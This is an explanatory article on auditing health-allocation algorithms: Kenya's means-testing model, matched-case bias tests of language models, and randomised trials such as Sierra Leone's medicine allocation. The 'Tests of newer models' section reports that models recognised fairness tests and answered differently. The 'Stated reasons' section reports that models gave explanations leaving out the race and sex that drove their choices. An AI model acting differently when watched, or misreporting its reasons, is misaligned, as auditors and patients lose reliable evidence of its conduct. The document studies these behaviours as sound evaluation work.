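The reporters built one model for towns and one for the countryside, as the authority had done. They fitted each to 80 percent of the survey households, then compared predicted consumption with the survey's figure for the other 20 percent. This tests whether the model predicts consumption accurately, but it can't show whether consumption is a fair basis for a premium that the law sets at 2.75 percent of income.

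The urban model explained 66 percent of the variation in consumption and the rural one 46 percent. These figures are typical of such models in other countries. The model overestimated consumption for 80 percent of the poorest households and was about right for only 16 percent. It underestimated consumption for more than 60 percent of the richest households.

The exclusion error, or the share of poor households the model missed, was 39 percent for the poorest 40 percent of households and over half for the poorest quarter. A lottery would have missed 60 percent of the first group and 75 percent of the second, so the model is much better than chance but still misses many poor people. Lighthouse Reports cites a study for the Australian aid agency in which similar models in four countries missed between 44 and 71 percent of poor households.

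The exclusion error also differed between groups. The model was more likely to miss poor households that had electricity, were mostly female, had a head who had finished secondary school, or lived in a richer county, because households with these traits are better off on average.

The government pays the whole premium for the poorest households. Officials identify these households through this kind of test, according to KEMRI-Wellcome, a health research programme in Kenya. A very poor family that the model misses could therefore lose a full subsidy, which is worse than paying a slightly higher bill.

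### Why regression pulls both extremes towards the middle

The errors at the two extremes are a predictable result of the method. Households that give the same 43 answers don't all consume the same amount. The model predicts roughly their average, which is too high for the poorest of them and too low for the richest.

The share of variation that a model explains, called R², also determines how far its predictions are pulled toward the mean. In a least-squares regression, a household's prediction is on average only R² times as far from the overall mean as its true value. Every prediction would be right if R² were 1, and all households would get the same prediction if it were 0.

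As an invented example, suppose the typical household consumes KSh8,000 per person a month, and the logarithm of consumption has a standard deviation of 0.6. A household two standard deviations below the mean consumes 8,000 × e^(−2 × 0.6), or about KSh2,410. With the rural R² of 0.46, the average prediction for such households is 8,000 × e^(−0.46 × 2 × 0.6), or about KSh4,610, nearly twice what they actually consume.

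| Household | True consumption | Typical prediction, R² = 0.46 | Typical prediction, R² = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor | KSh2,410 | KSh4,610 | KSh3,620 |
| Typical | KSh8,000 | KSh8,000 | KSh8,000 |
| Very rich | KSh26,560 | KSh13,890 | KSh17,660 |

The same model can be well calibrated. Among all the households predicted to consume KSh4,610, true consumption may well centre on that figure, because some are poorer and some are richer. To see that the model overestimates consumption for the poorest, the auditor has to group households by their true consumption.

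Better data would reduce the model's tendency to overcharge poor households and undercharge rich ones, but not eliminate it. The designers could also have lowered the predictions to protect poor households, but this would have meant charging rich ones even less. In Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026), the health economist David Khaoya, who worked on the early design, says the government knew of this trade-off and chose to assess the rich correctly. He says it reasoned that rich people would never report paying too little, while poor people could appeal if they paid too much.

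That reasoning depends on poor people appealing and getting a fair hearing. Most refusals in the Medicare figures were never appealed. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes Florence Atieno, a pregnant woman in Nairobi. She appealed through an automated line, which turned her down without giving a reason.

### The consultants' alternative

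The authority had hired the consultancy IDinsight to evaluate the model. In a report from just before the October 2024 launch, IDinsight called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". It said the survey contained too few very poor households and was out of date after several economic shocks.

Because no new national data were available, the consultants proposed using one model to sort households into low, middle and high income, then further models to place each household in a narrower band. Fixed rules would override some results. For example, a household whose head was retired or not working would be placed in the KSh5,000 to KSh10,000 band. The consultants estimated that their changes would improve predictions for low-income households by 7 percent, but did not guarantee an overall improvement.

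The reporters rebuilt this version too and found that it did worse, putting 47 percent of low-income households in the correct band, compared with 54 percent for the original model. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the consultants had collected some data of their own, while the reporters tested both versions on the 2021 survey. A rule that suits households in 2024 might not suit the earlier ones. Neither result suggests that the workaround would have solved the problem.

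It is also unclear whether the authority ever used the consultants' version. In February 2025, The Star's *SHA to snoop on mobile money, KRA records* reported that a new algorithm was coming that would draw more on other government databases. In November 2025, the authority described the original model to the reporters, but it later said, according to Nairobi Leo, that some of the criticism concerned features still under development.

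### The authority's defence

The authority argues that the old insurance fund was much less fair. Informal workers paid a flat KSh500 a month, or 5 percent of a KSh10,000 income, while someone earning KSh1 million paid 0.17 percent. This is a strong point against the old fund. The reporters did not compare the model with any other way of setting premiums, and a formula with large errors could still be fairer than a flat fee.

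The authority also says that most premiums are low. Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, gives its figures for informal households: 45 percent pay KSh300 to 500 a month, 47 percent pay KSh501 to 850, and 7.5 percent pay more than KSh1,000. These figures describe only the model's output, so they can't be used to judge its accuracy. A premium of KSh501 corresponds to an income of about KSh18,200, so a household in the second band that actually earns KSh11,000 would pay at least 65 percent too much. By these figures, more than half of informal households now owe more than the old flat fee, though the reform was meant to charge the better-off among them more.

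Africa Uncensored gives the example of an imaginary farming couple who earn KSh11,000 but whose predicted income is KSh18,500, partly because they own a phone and a radio. The premium is 2.75 percent of income, so they pay about KSh509, two-thirds more than the KSh303 they should pay under the new rule. They would have paid almost exactly the same amount under the old rule.

The authority says it groups households into bands and charges each the lowest rate in its band. If so, actual bills would be lower than the reporters' model implies, and some of the overcharging would disappear. The authority could support this by publishing the bands and the predictions for a sample of households with known incomes. The minimum premium of KSh300 also causes some overcharging. It equals 2.75 percent of about KSh10,900, so households with incomes below that would be overcharged even if every prediction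 were right.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

The rebuilt model is probably close to the real one, because it uses the same variables, survey and type of regression. Academics at three universities reviewed it. Lighthouse Reports also found its accuracy comparable to that reported in a working paper by someone involved in the system's early development. That paper may be Ng'ang'a and Khaoya (2025), in *Social protection in Kenya*, which the publisher withdrew in May 2026 at the authors' request. If so, the withdrawal weakens the comparison as evidence that the rebuilt model is close to the real one.

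The exact figures are less certain than the general pattern. The authority may have cleaned the data differently or adjusted the predictions afterwards. Real applicants also fill in the form themselves, and may hide a motorbike or misunderstand a question. The authority checks some answers against government records, but the examples in The Star involve catching car owners and frequent flyers who claim to be poor. These checks could reduce undercharging of the rich without helping the poor. Kenya's economy has also changed since 2021, which probably makes the real errors larger than those in the test.

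Some critics object to the approach itself. *Exclusion by Design*, a working paper from the International Labour Organization, argues that these tests are inaccurate and arbitrary and can't keep up with changing incomes. *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem*, by Maritim, Mbau and colleagues, reports that people involved in an earlier Kenyan subsidy programme worried that the test would miss poverty as local communities understand it. A reconstruction can't settle that objection, because it uses the survey's measure of poverty as the standard.

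Neither the American nor the Kenyan study tracked whether anyone went without care or became sicker because of the errors. Obermeyer and colleagues used other research to calculate that the differences they found in blood pressure and blood sugar correspond to 7.6 and 30 percent higher mortality, respectively. These figures indicate how much sicker the Black patients were, not how many would have lived longer in the programme.

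In Kenya, the reporters spoke to people who had stopped paying. One of them, Peris Nduta, lost her work washing clothes after she broke her leg, and could no longer afford the premium that covered her treatment. She might have struggled to pay even the minimum. The national figures are ambiguous in the same way. Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026) reports 16.8 million principal members in March 2026, of whom 12.6 million worked informally, but only 4.78 million active contributors. Most informal members were therefore not paying, but their premiums could have been wrong, or correct but still unaffordable, or they could have distrusted the scheme. The reporters' test can't show which explanation is right, because the households in it answered the survey about three years before anyone received a bill.

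## Testing models with constructed patients

Comparing a model's output with measured need can show that the model makes more mistakes about one group, but not which fact about those people causes the mistakes. Poor Kenyan households with electricity, for example, may also differ from other poor households in schooling and location. An auditor can isolate the effect of one fact by inventing patients. In a matched-case test, the auditor gives the model two versions of a patient that differ in one attribute, such as race or income, and compares the money, priority or tests the model recommends for each. Sickness can't confound the comparison because both versions are equally sick. Selective labels aren't a problem either, because the auditor sees the model's answer for both versions.

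One run of each version is enough for fixed rules or a regression like Kenya's, but most recent tests involve language models, whose answers vary from run to run.

### Telling an effect from noise

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked models to rate patients' pain and choose a painkiller, varying the patients' race and sex. Ministral 3, a small model, made different decisions about strong opioids in 17 percent of pairs of runs with identical prompts. When the patient's race or sex differed within the pair, the figure was 19 percent. An auditor who saw only the second figure might take it as evidence of serious bias, although random variation between runs accounts for nearly all of it.

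Many models accept a seed, a number that fixes their random choices. Giving both versions of a patient the same seed reduces the noise in the comparison. With matched seeds, Ministral's decision changed in only 8 percent of pairs.

Running the model more often can't make up for having few cases. Suppose an auditor writes six cases, and the model gives the Black patient less than the White patient in all six. If race made no difference, the chance that all six differences would go in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 percent, which passes the usual 5 percent threshold. But an auditor who compares seven kinds of patient with a White man has seven chances of a false alarm. A common correction, the Holm procedure, requires the smallest of the seven probabilities to be below 0.05 ÷ 7, or about 0.7 percent. Six cases can't produce a probability that low, however many times the auditor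 runs each one.

Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons across 17 models. If there were no real differences, up to about 69 would pass the 5 percent significance threshold by chance, on average. Twenty-five passed, and none remained significant after correction for all the comparisons.

An auditor who finds no difference should also report how large a difference the test could have missed. On 50 cases written by a clinician, Young and Matthews could rule out differences in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. For opioid decisions, they could rule out only gaps of more than about 16 percentage points, so there could still be a gap large enough to matter to patients.

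### Attributes that should change a decision

Some attributes are medically relevant. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old shouldn't get the same answer about routine bowel cancer screening. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) argue in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* that coverage criteria legitimately differ between groups, so their company compares groups' error rates on real cases instead of their approval rates. With constructed patients, the auditor can state in the prompt that both patients have the same need and prognosis. If the prompt leaves out prognosis, a model may reasonably use age to estimate it.

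Identity can also be a poor proxy for a relevant fact. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested how models such as GPT-4o assign appointments when given only the patients' demographic details. Most of the models preferred cisgender patients for prostate checks. The relevant fact is whether the patient has a prostate, and many transgender women do.

### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

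The best-known matched-case test is a 2025 study in Nature Medicine by Mahmud Omar and colleagues. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, about six for each combination of model, case and background. They compared these answers with doctors' judgments and with each model's answers to the same case without a background.

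Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes. These differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

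More care isn't always better for the patient, since an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that instructions in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67 percent of cases. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often.

### Choosing between two patients

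Unlike Omar and colleagues, Gandhi and Balas (2026) made a model allocate a limited supply. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, a GPT-5 chat model chose between two patients 30,618 times. The resources in the seven scenarios included a place with a complex care team, a grant for rehabilitation equipment and financial support from a hospital foundation. The researchers told the model that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit.

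If the model ignored everything else, it would choose each patient half the time. Instead, it chose an Indigenous patient over an otherwise identical White patient 81 percent of the time, and a Black patient over an otherwise identical White patient 66 percent of the time. It chose high-status professionals over hourly workers only about 30 percent of the time. It also chose major donors and friends of the hospital's leaders less often, whereas real hospitals often favour them. It chose a 90-year-old over a 60-year-old 41 percent of the time.

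The model also picked the first patient in 77 percent of comparisons, which is why the study's odds ratios look more dramatic than its percentages. The odds ratio for high-status work is 0.064, which would mean that patients with high-status jobs were picked only 6 percent of the time if order had no effect. But the model often picked the first patient regardless of occupation, so the auditor should report percentages averaged over both orders.

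Some people would consider it fair to favour disadvantaged patients. Gandhi and Balas object mainly that nobody decided the model should do this. The case against the model is weaker in the foundation scenario, where the penalty for high-status work was largest, because the prompt made the patients' clinical needs equal but not their financial needs, and a hedge fund manager presumably needs a grant less. But financial need doesn't explain everything, because unemployed patients did slightly worse than hourly workers.

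The forced choice probably exaggerates these effects. When a model must pick between two patients who are equal in every way that should matter, only irrelevant facts are left to decide it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) gave 12 models the option of allocating a kidney at random between two patients, one of whom had harmed their own health, for example by drinking heavily. The models held that patient about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, but mostly chose random allocation.

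*Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on pairs of patients with slightly different chances of successful treatment. One patient had an 85 percent chance and the other 82.5 or 78.75 percent, and success would give either patient about 20 QALYs. The researchers asked the models how strongly they would prioritise each patient, then added one sentence, such as that the patient with the lower chance was a caregiver, and asked again. Caregiving and low income moved priority towards the patient with the lower chance, while sex made no meaningful difference. The shifts were smaller when the gap in expected benefit was larger.

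For half of the 32 combinations of model and attribute, the size of the shift depended on whether the model could see its previous answer. A payer that updates a patient's file and asks the model to reconsider could therefore get a different priority from one that starts a new session with the same facts. An auditor has to test the model the way the payer uses it.

### A model as insurance reviewer

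In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the role of an insurer's medical reviewer. The patients needed their tongues rebuilt after cancer surgery, and the model could approve either a flap of tissue from the forearm or a cheaper skin graft. The researchers told the model to be unbiased and ran 19,900 simulations, 100 for each patient profile. The table shows how often it approved the flap.

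| | Man, 30 | Man, 60 | Aged 30, high socioeconomic status | Aged 30, low socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 48% | 40% | 45% |
| White | 60% | 49% | 24% | 39% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Black | 30% | 44% | 57% | 44% |

With 100 runs, each figure is uncertain by up to about 10 points. The gap between White and Black men aged 30 is too large to be noise. But when the profile gave socioeconomic status instead of sex, Black patients did better than White ones. According to the paper's text, Asian patients of high status did best, which doesn't match these rates. The results are good evidence that the model's answers depended on irrelevant details, but not that it consistently disfavoured one race.

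The racial gaps almost disappeared when the researchers added details of the tumour and a statement that the surgeon expected better results from the flap. The model then approved the flap in 98 to 100 percent of runs for every combination of race with age and sex or status. This shows that a clear medical case can outweigh the patient's background, but not that the model is fair in close cases, since the added text strongly favoured the flap. Even with these details, the model approved the flap for only 60 percent of patients who used illicit drugs.

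### Tests of newer models

GPT-4o and the GPT-5 version that Gandhi and Balas tested in October 2025 are now old. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on medical triage, hiring and lending. They signalled race and gender only through names. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic difference they measured, or larger.

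To check that the test could find bias, the researchers planted artificial differences in the triage rankings. They recovered the large ones reliably but not the smallest. The test could have missed a penalty of up to about 0.23 places in a ranking of four patients.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When candidates differed only in name, the models always ranked them equally and, when asked about the purpose of the request, usually described it as a fairness or bias test. The researchers therefore relied on rankings in which the candidates also varied in quality, which hid the comparison. Only 2 percent of the models' open-ended answers described these rankings as fairness tests.

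The 17 models Young and Matthews tested included Beam, released in October 2026. Within individual models, the few differences that remained after correction all favoured Black patients. The choice of model mattered far more. One model gave the same White men the high opioid dose in 6 percent of its answers, and another did so in 93 percent. Both models would do well on a matched-case test, even though at least one of them must often choose the wrong dose.

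Newer models may be fairer, but changes in the tasks could also explain the difference in results. Names are a weaker signal than an explicit label, and Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. Rerunning Gandhi and Balas's prompts on newer models would better test whether they are fairer. None of these studies covers the strongest models on sale at the end of 2026.

### Stated reasons

Wu and colleagues' results illustrate why an auditor can't rely on a model's explanations of its decisions. GPT-4o chose the cheaper graft for the 30-year-old Black man in 70 of 100 runs and for the White man in 40. Taken at face value, race made the difference in at least 30 of those 70 runs. The model's explanations included faster recovery or lower cost but consistently left out race and sex. Some described race and status as irrelevant even when they clearly affected the choice. Poor wound healing was given as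 a reason for the flap in some patients and for the graft in others.

*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) found the same problem when seven models recommended doctors. The models slightly favoured doctors with female or minority names, but their explanations never mentioned this.

A model's answer can also depend on how the auditor asks. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list of possible purposes, the models labelled 70 percent of the disguised rankings as fairness tests, compared with 2 percent in free answers. The models gave the same label to 74 percent of rankings with no demographic comparison.

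Explanations are still useful as hypotheses. GPT-4o's explanation for one graft was that the patient lived in a rural area with little specialist care. An auditor can rewrite the case so that the patient lives in a city and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, an insurer's refusal letter that gives this reason misinforms the patient.

### Testing a whole budget

Testing one or two patients at a time doesn't show how a bias affects the distribution of a fixed budget. Suppose a model scores 100 patients on a 100-point scale and wrongly deducts 3 points from everyone in a rural area. If the budget covers all 100 patients, nobody loses care. If it covers 20, only rural patients who would otherwise have scored up to 3 points above the cut-off can lose their places, and each lost place goes to someone else. An auditor can measure this by having the model score the whole list with and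 without the attribute, applying the real budget, and counting who gains and loses a place.

A whole-budget simulation can also compare allocation rules. Suppose a payer can fund extra care for 10 of 20 patients. Ten have a 40 percent risk of hospital admission, which the care would reduce to 38 percent. The other ten have a 20 percent risk, which it would reduce to 10 percent. With the same risk predictions, funding the ten patients at higher risk prevents 0.2 admissions on average, while funding the other ten prevents one.

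*Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026) shows this on a larger scale, using entirely synthetic data. The simulation has 500 emergency patients, 50 scanning slots and 30 monitored beds. One rule gives slots and beds to patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold until none are left. The other gives them to the patients with the largest expected benefit, weighted by severity. With equally accurate risk predictions, the second rule produced 18 to 25 percent more benefit, and its advantage grew as resources became scarcer.

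The direction of this result is almost guaranteed, because the simulation scores both rules largely by what the second one tries to maximise. The second rule also needs an estimate of how much each patient would gain, which a risk prediction doesn't provide. A real payer would have to estimate this from data on the effects of care, so the 18 to 25 percent is an illustration, not a forecast.

### From constructed patients to real ones

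Constructed cases are short and tidy, while real prior authorization files can run to hundreds of pages of scanned notes. Since irrelevant details seem to matter most in close cases, their effect on real patients depends on how many cases are close. If a model has a 30-point gap in approval rates for the 5 percent of requests that are close, and no gap for the rest, the overall gap is 1.5 points. The auditor needs the payer's real requests to find out what share are close. An auditor could alter real files instead of constructing cases, but a patient's sex or background may appear throughout the notes, so changing one line can make the record contradict itself.

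Staff can also reduce or increase the effect. Anterior's software can approve a request or send it to a human reviewer, but can't recommend a refusal. A biased answer would at first delay the request, and the outcome would then depend on the reviewer. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, Omar's team planned to try models in hospitals to measure their real-world impact.

Invented patients also have no health outcomes. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which patients had better speech and swallowing after a flap than after simpler repairs, but the operation is longer and requires more intensive care afterwards. To learn how much harm the cheaper graft did, an auditor would have to follow real patients whose insurer's software changed which operation they got.

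## Randomised and staggered introduction

An auditor can measure how a system affects patients by choosing at random who comes under it. Suppose the programme in the earlier example can afford extra care for only 100 of its 200 highest-risk patients and draws lots among them. About 24 of the 100 winners and 30 of the 100 losers then die within a year. The difference of 6 percentage points is the effect of the funding. The lottery ignores how frail patients are, including frailty that nobody recorded, so apart from luck, the losers' death rate is what the winners' would have been without the money.

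That lottery measures only the effect of the money. To test the model, the auditor has to randomly assign some patients, clinics or districts to get their share from the model and others to get it from the old method, with equal budgets.

### What to randomise

Randomising individual patients gives the most precise estimate for a given number of people. But the same staff usually treat both groups, so a system can also change the care of patients in the comparison group. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports this kind of spillover in a trial where a model prompted cancer clinicians to have these conversations with certain patients. The conversations also became more common among patients the model hadn't flagged. An auditor who used those patients as the comparison group would have underestimated the effect.

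*Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (2023) describes rules that score each person separately and give the available places to the highest scorers. Under these rules, a woman with a score of 70 may get a place if she is assigned to one random half of the patients but not the other, because the result depends on who else is in her half. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) points out that this dependence violates the assumptions of standard statistical tests, and provides a corrected method.

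Randomising whole clinics or districts avoids most spillover between patients who share staff, but leaves far fewer units to compare. It also doesn't prevent spillover between districts that share a budget. Suppose two districts each receive 100 boxes of a medicine and dispense 80. New software in the first district requests 120 boxes, which leaves 80 for the second. The first now dispenses 96 and the second 64. Comparing the two suggests that the software raised consumption by half, although patients still get 160 boxes in total. To prevent this, the payer can fix each group's supply before the software runs.

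A payer that wants the system in every clinic can still randomise the order in which clinics get it. In this staggered introduction, clinics that are waiting are compared with those that have started. The comparison ends when the last clinics join, so slow effects are hard to detect.

### Difference-in-differences

With only a few districts, chance may leave the groups quite different at the start. Difference-in-differences allows for this by comparing how much each group changed. The invented figures below are packs of medicine dispensed per clinic each month.

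| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with the software | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| Other districts | 60 | 68 | +8 |

The estimated effect is 15 − 8 = 7 packs. The "after" column alone would suggest that the software did harm, and the first row alone would suggest that it added all 15 packs. The method assumes that the first group would also have gained 8 packs without the software.

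Synthetic difference-in-differences depends less on that assumption. It weights the control clinics so that their average follows the same path as the treated clinics before the change. If the treated districts are mostly rural, for example, rural control clinics may get more weight than those in the capital. The method also gives more weight to the earlier periods that best match the later ones among the controls, and then subtracts as before. The weights match the two groups only on their past, so they cannot correct for an outbreak that later hits only the treated districts.

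### Sierra Leone's medicine allocation

The Sierra Leone study used this method. Chung and colleagues published the final version in *Nature* in April 2026. Their preprint, *Improving Access to Essential Medicines in Sierra Leone via Machine Learning*, describes the design and the checks in detail.

Under the old system, the National Medical Supplies Agency divided its stock among 16 districts, and each district divided its share among its clinics. The Excel tool relied on each clinic's average consumption over three months, and district managers often corrected its results because they didn't trust them. Some clinics ran out while others had medicine left over.

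The new software first forecasts demand for each product at each clinic. Each combination had on average only 28 reliable monthly figures, too few to fit a separate model. The researchers therefore trained one random forest on all the medicines and another on supplies such as gloves, so that forecasts for a clinic with poor records could use patterns found elsewhere. They left out months when a clinic ran out of a product, because consumption then understates demand.

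The researchers added artificial data points to make up for the gaps in poorer areas' records. They used satellite images of vegetation to find areas of likely human activity, and travel times to work out which clinic people would probably use. They then used population maps and the census to estimate the number of women and children nearby. These data points pull the forecast towards a population-based estimate where real records are scarce.

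The researchers trained the model twice, using the first version's deliveries to find the clinics likely to run short, which should therefore get extra weight.

The last step is the optimisation. The software draws many possible levels of demand from the forecast and chooses the deliveries that minimise the average of

Σ max(demand − delivery − stock on hand, 0)

across clinics, without exceeding the central stock. Suppose two clinics with empty shelves share 100 packs. One needs 40 or 80 packs with equal probability, and the other always needs 50. Dividing the packs in proportion to average demand gives them about 55 and 45, with an expected shortage of about 17. Giving each clinic 50 reduces it to 15, because the second clinic is certain to use its last five packs and the first may not need them.

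In May 2023 the government introduced the software in five districts chosen through a randomised schedule: Tonkolili, Falaba, Karene, Kono and Pujehun. These districts contained 312 of the 1,058 clinics and other facilities in the analysis, and the other 746 served as controls. The government had already set the total supply and the control districts' share, so the software could distribute only what remained for the five. Any gain in those five districts therefore couldn't have come from medicines the software took from the control districts. Deliveries finished in July, after delays caused partly by a presidential election.

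The researchers estimated that consumption in the five districts was 19 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The government soon extended the software to the whole country. Penn Today reports that it now covers an estimated 2 million women and children and costs $30 a month to run. The preprint had put the number of women and children at 3.7 million.

### How much of the gain came from the model

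The researchers made several checks.

| Check | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary difference-in-differences | 21% more consumption |
| Clinics that had previously run out of stock | 32% more in the final paper, 44% in the preprint |
| Comparison with 25 products outside the system | 48% more in the preprint's main text, 40% in its supplement |
| Number of times clinics ran out of a product | Fewer, but possibly by chance |

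Trends in the two groups also did not differ significantly before the software arrived. The comparison with other products is useful because an event that affects a whole district, such as a flood, should affect both sets of products. But the products were not assigned to the groups at random. Some were outside the system because a third party controlled them, and others because they had too little history to forecast.

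The number of districts limits the certainty of the main result. Clinics in the same district share managers, roads and outbreaks, so the 312 treated clinics aren't 312 independent tests. The preprint's margin of error appears to be calculated as if they were. An auditor could instead repeat the analysis for each of the 4,368 ways to choose five districts out of 16 and see how often a gain this large appears. This is possible with the paper's public data deposit, *Data from* (2026), which lists each clinic's district and consumption.

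The 19 percent increase may be in a standardised score rather than in the amount of medicine. According to the preprint, the researchers took each clinic's consumption of a product, subtracted the average across clinics and divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the average is 500 tablets and the standard deviation is 1,000. A clinic that dispenses 1,000 tablets scores 0.5. If it dispenses 1,095, its score rises by 19 percent to 0.595, but it dispenses only 9.5 percent more tablets. The data deposit still includes these averages and standard deviations, so the final paper probably uses a similar scale. A plain count of packs would be easier to interpret.

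Missing records could also have affected the result. For iron tablets, the share of missing data in treated clinics fell from 78 to 53 percent after the introduction, while in control clinics it rose from 77 to 84 percent. For some other products, the treated clinics' records became worse relative to those of the control clinics. The researchers filled the gaps in three ways, and the effect remained statistically significant each time. But the estimates were 0.037, 0.068 and 0.076 on the preprint's scale, compared with 0.124 for the ordinary difference-in-differences. The smaller estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, because filling gaps with averages tends to shrink real differences, but they make the size of the gain less certain.

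Patients may also have crossed district borders. In *Behind the Paper*, a team member describes small clinics that were often closed, forcing patients to travel to larger ones. If people from control districts went to treated districts because the medicine was in stock there, consumption would rise in the treated districts and fall in the control districts, and the comparison would overstate the gain.

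The analysis by compliance is weak evidence that following the software more closely leads to larger gains. Actual deliveries matched the software's proposals by 96 to 100 percent in three districts, 93 percent in Kono and 89 percent in Pujehun. Chung and colleagues counted only the first three as compliant and estimated a 36 percent increase in consumption there. They divided the effect of being chosen for the software, about 0.16, by 0.45, roughly the share of the chosen group that complied. The result, 0.36, assumes that the software had no effect in Kono and Pujehun, even though both followed most of its proposals. An ordinary regression in the same table gives −0.045, a slight fall in consumption in the compliant districts.

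Even if the whole gain is real, the model may not have produced most of it. The reform also replaced allocation through districts with direct allocation to clinics, and the researchers trained policymakers and frontline workers. In a test before the launch, on past data with tight supplies, the system left 98 percent less unmet demand than the Excel tool, but only 27 percent less than a simple rule that shared out stock by the number of women and children in each area. On these figures, if the Excel tool left 100 patients without medicine, the population rule would have left about three and the full system two. The population rule might therefore have achieved nearly all of the improvement.

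The agency could test this without finding more districts. The software allocates each product separately, so the agency could randomly assign some products to the model and others to the population rule. Both groups of products would be delivered directly to clinics.

Higher consumption also doesn't necessarily mean better health. The researchers measured consumption because clinics don't record the patients they turn away. They argue that if demand is fixed, every extra pack dispensed means one less unmet need. But demand can rise when people hear that a clinic has medicine, and not everyone who receives a medicine benefits from it. The effect on how many clinics ran out of stock was uncertain, but the researchers reply that reducing this number was never the goal. An agency could reduce it by sending nothing to a few of the largest clinics, which would harm more patients.

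### The Camden trial

The clearest warning against studies without a control group comes from a programme that did not use AI to choose its patients. In Camden, New Jersey, a coalition of health care providers sent nurses and social workers to people who were often in hospital. Staff found these patients in a daily feed of hospital records, using fixed criteria such as a recent earlier admission and at least two chronic conditions. The programme was famous and had spread to other cities. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care.

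Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3 percent of the programme's patients and 61.7 percent of the control group were readmitted. After adjustment, the programme group's rate was 0.8 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 points lower to 7.6 points higher. The trial could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but it ruled out the large reductions that some similar programmes had achieved with less complex patients.

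A before-and-after comparison of the programme's patients would have shown a 38-point fall in the share admitted to hospital. This is because the programme accepted only people who had been in hospital during the previous six months, so the "before" figure was always 100 percent. The share fell just as much in the control group. When the researchers instead used the period 12 to 18 months before enrolment as the baseline, admissions appeared to rise by 29 points.

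Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 30 percent chance of a hospital stay in any half-year. About 300 go into hospital in the first half-year, and a programme enrols them all. Even if the programme does nothing, only about 90 of them return in the second half-year, a fall of 70 percent. Real patients' risks vary, and some patients stay ill, but extreme values still tend to fall back. The same problem arises when a model selects people with unusually high past costs.

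Some people think the trial understated the programme's benefit. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, found fewer readmissions at 30 and 90 days among patients who participated more. Three of the five authors work for the coalition. The result is a reason to look for ways to keep patients involved, but the trial did not randomise how much they participated, so patients who keep appointments may have done better anyway.

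### Trials in which a model chose the patients

*Care Coordination for High-Need, High-Cost Commercially Insured Patients* (Duru, Harwood and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial that did use a model. A US insurer used its own models to find people likely to remain among the most expensive 5 percent of its members, then randomly assigned them to telephone calls from nurses or to usual care. Among 93,379 patients, emergency visits were the same in both groups, and hospital admissions and costs did not differ significantly. Average monthly costs were $2,568 with the programme and $2,507 without it. The control group's monthly costs had averaged $3,916 the year before, so they fell by about 36 percent with almost no help from the programme.

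Only 26 percent of the patients offered the programme took part, and 5 percent of the control group did too. The researchers estimated the effect on people who joined because of the offer and still found no benefit, which suggests that low take-up wasn't the only problem. The insurer excluded 63,723 patients after randomising them, but the remaining groups looked alike and kept the original 60:40 split.

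The same models chose both groups, so this trial tested the nurses' calls, not the choice of patients. A model might do better by selecting people the programme can help. *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* (Escobar, Flagg and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this approach at Kaiser Permanente, a US health system. The model compared each patient's predicted risk of readmission with and without follow-up calls, and selected lower-risk patients with a large predicted benefit. Of 9,959 randomised patients, 7.7 percent of those assigned to the calls and 8.2 percent of the others returned to hospital within 30 days. The difference could easily be due to chance. Case managers could override the assignments, which made a real effect harder to detect.

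The same study shows how misleading the alternatives to randomisation can be. Before the trial, 12.5 percent of similar patients who were referred to the programme returned to hospital or died, compared with 9.9 percent of those who were not. The programme looks harmful in this comparison, probably because case managers had picked sicker people. The researchers also report that readmissions, relative to the number expected, fell by about 19 percent between the earlier period and the trial, which they see as support for the programme. But the randomised groups differed by only about 6 percent, so most of the fall probably had another cause.

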